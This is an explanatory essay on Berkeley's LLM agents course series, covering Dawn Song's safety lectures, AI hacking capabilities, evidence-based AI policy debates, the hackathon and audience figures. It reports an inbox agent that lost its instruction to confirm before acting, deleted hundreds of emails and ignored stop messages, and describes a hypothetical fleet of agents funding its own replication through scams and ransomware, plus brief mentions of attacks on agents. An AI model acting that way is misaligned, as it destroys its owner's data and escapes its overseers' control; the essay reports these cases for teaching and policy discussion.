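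It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. In May, 21 organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

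By May 2026, early fears of a surge in hacking looked exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But Epoch AI expected that if AI hacking abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took their warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands.

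Song's prediction has been more accurate for attacks on people. Guo and colleagues found that AI-assisted fraud was already common in 2025, while most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. Proofs about software offer no protection against fraud like a case in Hong Kong, where criminals used a fake video of a company's finance chief to steal $25 million.

### How the lecture changed

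Song lectured again for Berkeley on 28 April and 8 December 2025. The title was now "Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI", which replaced "trustworthy" with "secure" and dropped the mention of policy. According to *Lecture 12*, in December she referred students to her keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for the safety of language models on their own, and described agents as systems that combine neural and ordinary software.

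On 2 April 2026 she and Matt White of the Linux Foundation spoke in New York at MCP Dev Summit North America, a meeting for developers who connect agents to tools. Much of their talk was about how design choices create risk. They listed seven such choices, including how much outside data an agent reads, whether it has a lasting memory and which tools it can use. They advised allowing only as much flexibility as the task needs. The kettle agent, for instance, has to read web pages but doesn't need a lasting memory or an email account.

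Song and White opened with a failure that involved no attacker. In February 2026, a safety director at Meta told an agent to manage her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. The agent ran short of working memory and compressed its earlier context, which removed her instruction. It then deleted hundreds of emails and ignored messages from her phone telling it to stop, until she ran to her computer and shut it down. The case usefully corrects the 2024 lecture's emphasis on attackers by showing that an agent can lose its owner's instructions even if it resists every attack.

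The figures for AI's hacking ability had also changed. According to the talk, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a 12 percent success rate on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 had a 65 percent success rate.

### Evidence-based policy and its critics

The 2024 lecture ended with policy. Song drew on a proposal of 24 September 2024 that she had written with 16 other researchers, after a fierce debate over SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, set five priorities:

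- Understand the risks of AI better.
- Make the design and development of AI more transparent, possibly with a registry of capable models.
- Set up early warning systems, with tests before release and reports of harm afterwards.
- Develop defences, including safer models and better protection for society against misuse.
- Build trust within a divided AI community.

They wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions that anyone could find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in its bioweapons tests.

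The proposal also called for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a dangerous new AI ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will soon cause large cyberattacks might still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic's capability thresholds apply the same idea to a single company.

The most disputed passage was the proposal that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation.

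Casper and colleagues distinguished rules on what developers may do with their systems from rules on how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argued that ignorance can justify postponing restrictions but is a reason to introduce reporting duties now. They also called the proposal's milestones "unworkably vague" and noted that it didn't disclose five authors' industry ties.

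The objection has force, but the proposal had already said that transparency requirements would help, so it was closer to its critics than the disputed passage suggests. Song and her coauthors went further in a revised version, published in *Science* on 31 July 2025 with three additional authors. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels as well as the critics' paper. They now argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence by requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encouraging tests before release, and protecting good-faith outside researchers from legal action. They dropped the demand for a high standard of evidence and disclosed industry ties, including Song's with Virtue AI, which sells AI security products.

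That June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argued that well-designed policy can speed up scientific understanding. It drew on the International AI Safety Report's account of an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes this dilemma. Reporting duties ease it because they are useful even if the feared risk never appears. The dilemma remains hard for restrictions on what developers may build or release. Even Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to delay such restrictions.

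## How far did the course reach?

The available enrolment figures for the autumn 2024 course are from its first week, when it had over 400 students on campus and nearly 5,000 online, according to Coconote's notes on the opening lecture. Berkeley was still expanding the campus class, so the number there may have risen. The software that produced the notes garbled the instructors' names, so it could have got a number wrong too.

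Better figures don't seem to be public, and neither do counts of how many people finished the course or watched the recordings. On campus, 400 students in groups of five would make about 80 projects, but it isn't clear how many were about safety.

### The hackathon

The hackathon that ran alongside the course is better documented. Berkeley RDI offered more than $100,000 in prizes and at least as much in resources and credits. Some sponsors were also recruiting. Sierra, which makes conversational AI agents for companies, held an information session about its software and its jobs for new graduates.

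Over 3,000 people from 127 countries took part in the hackathon, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Youth-AI-Safety named a winning team in international hackathon*. The hackathon was open to people who weren't taking the course, so some of the 3,000 may not have been among its 5,000 online students. It is unclear whether all 3,000 submitted a project or some only signed up.

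There were five tracks, and AllHackathons' *LLM Agents MOOC Hackathon* gives the organisers' descriptions:

- Applications was for agents with a particular use, from coding assistants to personal companions.
- Benchmarks was for new or better ways to test and compare agents.
- Fundamentals was for improvements to basic abilities such as memory, planning and tool use.
- Safety covered misuse, privacy, interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and wider effects on society.
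- Decentralized and Multi-Agents was for systems in which several agents work together.

About 75 percent of participants, or roughly 2,250 people, were in the Applications track. That left about 750 across the other four tracks, so Safety probably attracted only a small minority.

However, some people worked on safety in other tracks. Youth-AI-Safety, a team from Illinois, came eighth in the Applications track with a project on the risks generative AI poses to teenagers. Its members had found in earlier research that parents often don't know about these risks and struggle to manage them.

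They began by collecting chat logs from young people, a large set of Reddit posts and a database of AI incidents. From these they developed a taxonomy of the risks young people face when they use AI. They then labelled the chat logs according to the taxonomy to create a dataset for detecting risks. Finally, they built YouthSafeAgent, a tool that monitors a child's conversations with AI in real time and lets parents step in. This monitoring reduces teenagers' privacy somewhat, and the team planned to take feedback from parents and young people before releasing the tool.

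It is hard to say how much the course contributed to this project. The team of two professors, two doctoral students and an undergraduate was building on its own earlier research, and may have benefited more from the course's deadline and audience than from its teaching.

The winners of the Decentralized and Multi-Agents track were also established researchers. According to the Singapore University of Technology and Design's page *LLM Agents MOOC Hackathon 2025* (2025), the team included one of the university's faculty fellows and researchers from other universities and from the games company Roblox. They gave agents a structured way to communicate and a memory organised as a graph of connected facts. The agents cooperated to collect items in a multiplayer version of Crafter, a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft.

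Neither university names the winners of the Safety track, and a list of them seems hard to find. This makes it difficult to judge what the hackathon produced on the subject of the last two lectures.

### Reuse at other universities

The clearest evidence that the safety lectures reached other classrooms is a session on AI safety and security that Lau taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in spring 2025. Lau credited Mann's and Song's lectures among 20 sources. Lau used Mann's material on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Lau also used Song's material on the three classes of risk, the distinction between safety and security, and the case for secure-by-design systems, along with Song's predictions about whether AI would help attackers or defenders, which Lau labelled "circa Dec 2024".

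Lau also compared Anthropic's policy with Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which works similarly. Google sets critical levels of ability and designs its tests to warn that a model is approaching one early enough to prepare safeguards. One of Lau's examples was a fleet of AI agents that runs on cloud servers and gets money through scams, ransomware or gig work. The agents spend the money on computing power to run more agents.

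The session also included a much stricter proposal for computer hardware that would run only software with a proof of its safety. Lau asked whether this was wishful thinking, given the commercial and geopolitical interests involved. Berkeley's students had heard a co-founder of one company discuss its policy. Students in Hong Kong could compare that policy with a rival's and with a proposal that wouldn't rely on companies' promises.

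Some of the 2024 teaching also seems to have reached students in another course indirectly, through one of the later Berkeley courses. In spring 2026, *LLM Agent Basics* (Qi, 2026) used slides credited to "Berkeley Agent Course 2025", one of those successors. One of the slides lists the same five challenges, including safety and privacy, that Song presented on the first day in 2024. Qi's suggested student projects also closely resemble the hackathon's tracks.

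The teachers of these two courses put their slides online and credited their sources. Other teachers may have used the lectures without leaving a public trace, so two is a minimum.

### The later courses

Berkeley RDI followed the 2024 course with Advanced LLM Agents in spring 2025, which had more on reasoning, code and mathematics. Xinyun Chen gave the first lecture, on techniques that improve a model's reasoning while it is answering. Later speakers covered AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, and the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. Song gave the last lecture, again on safety.

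A third course, Agentic AI, began on 15 September 2025. Yann Dubois of OpenAI gave the first lecture, on how developers train the models behind agents. According to Berkeley RDI's summary, training has three stages. The model first learns to predict text from the internet, which takes months and costs more than $10 million. It then practises reasoning on about a million questions with objective answers, which takes weeks and costs more than $1 million. Finally, developers adjust it to people's preferences, which takes days and costs more than $100,000.

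Judging by the titles, only one of the twelve lectures in the third course, Song's, was mainly about safety, compared with two in 2024. Mann's lecture had covered both measurement and company safety policies. Later lectures returned to measurement, including one on evaluating agents and another on statistical noise in benchmark scores, but none was devoted to company safety policies.

No new MOOC seems to have followed in 2026. Berkeley RDI held a large summit in August, and by then Song was also a vice-president of AI research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

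### Berkeley RDI's larger numbers

Berkeley RDI has published much larger audience figures since 2024, but none is for the autumn 2024 course. On 10 September 2025, five days before the third course began, it invited people in *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025) to join a "community of over 25,000 eager learners". The figure was over 32,000 in *Announcing*, its launch notice for a new competition that autumn. By 7 January 2026 it was about 40,000, and Berkeley RDI still gave that number in February.

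These are running totals. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*, an event page, puts the community around the whole series of MOOCs at 40,000, and PyTorch's *AgentX–AgentBeats Competition* calls its members "registered learners". The growth from nearly 5,000 to over 25,000 in a year could include late registrations for the first course, all those for the second, and early ones for the third. The totals don't show how many belong to each course, or whether someone who registered for two is counted once or twice.

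Several other figures are easy to confuse with these. In February 2026 Berkeley RDI said its wider community had over 56,000 "developers and builders", and its newsletter has had over 62,000 subscribers. The 2025 summit had more than 40,000 online participants. The later total for the MOOCs is the same but counts a different group of people. The 2026 summit had about 5,000 people in person and about 100,000 viewers online.

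A survey of attendees after the 2026 summit offers a small clue about how much this audience cares about safety. They named Song among their favourite speakers. AI safety is listed last of the ten sessions and themes that interested them most, after robotics, business uses and software engineering, but Berkeley RDI doesn't say whether the list is in order of popularity.

### The AgentX–AgentBeats competition

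The competition launched in autumn 2025 succeeded the hackathon and offered over $1 million in prizes and resources. In the first phase, teams built benchmarks as "green agents", which set tasks for other agents and assess the results. In the second, they built "purple agents" to do well on the best of those benchmarks.

One project idea from Berkeley's slides, which Qi reused, shows how this could work for security. Several agents attack a deliberately vulnerable computer, and the first to take it over and put its name on a web page there wins. The designer needs a way to check that the winner really exploited a flaw, and also has to guard against an agent wrecking the environment, which would make the test meaningless.

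An agent that acts as an examiner can respond to what another agent does, which a fixed list of questions can't. But an examiner that improvises may also score the same behaviour inconsistently. To deal with this, OUNLP (2025), a research lab that joined both the third course and the competition, described the use of deterministic verifiers, which are fixed checks that always score the same result the same way.

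More than 1,300 teams had signed up by 7 January 2026, according to Berkeley RDI, but that figure doesn't show how many finished a project. The second phase started on 23 February and its final round closed on 24 May.

Safety was more prominent in the competition than in that autumn's lectures. The plan for the second phase had nine tracks, including one on agent safety and one on cybersecurity and software testing. The cloud company Lambda ran a separate agent security track in which contestants' agents attacked and defended against each other, the kind of contest Song had described in 2024.

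### Who watched the safety lectures?

Registration measures interest at the start of a course. Many online students had probably left by the time Mann and Song spoke, eleven and twelve weeks after the first lecture.

Participation fell steeply in a comparable online course on LLMs from the same year, DataTalks.Club's *LLM Zoomcamp 2024*. Students submitted 815 pieces of homework in the week of 17 June, but only 64 in the week of 12 August and 117 the week after. 170 people earned certificates. If activity at Berkeley had fallen by the same proportion, about 400 to 700 of the 5,000 online students would still have been active near the end. The real number could be quite different, since people can watch a lecture without doing the homework, and many who register for a free course never start it.

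Huegle, Michaeli and Seegerer (2024) list common reasons for leaving a MOOC, including lack of time, weak motivation, too little background knowledge and isolation. According to ACTION, Berkeley's online students could talk to each other on a Discord server, which may have helped with isolation. But the course relied heavily on research papers, so people without much background would have found it hard to keep up.

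The recordings make the course's reach harder to judge, because someone who left in October could return for the safety lectures later, and someone who never registered could watch only those. For example, *Reflection*, a blog post about the autumn 2025 course, is by someone who watched the MOOC mainly for Song's lecture on safety and had already published research on TRAP, an attack that uses images to mislead agents in ways people can't see.

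*Reflection* agreed with Song that safety depends on the whole system and not just the model, and called it "validating, but also unsettling" to see familiar problems become part of a formal course. It also applied Song's point that attack is easier than defence to academic careers. A paper that breaks a system is fairly easy to write and check, while reviewers may treat any gap in a proposed defence as a failure, so researchers have an incentive to keep publishing attacks.

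This viewer engaged closely with the lecture but already knew much of its content. A view count would not distinguish this person from a beginner who learned everything from the lecture or someone who closed the video after a minute.

Results from the weekly quizzes would be better evidence. The organisers could compare how many people took the first quiz and the last two, and how well they did. Even good scores would show only that students had understood the lectures. To find out whether the teaching led anyone to build safer agents, someone would have to compare the agents students built after it with those they built before, or with those of similar developers who hadn't taken the course.
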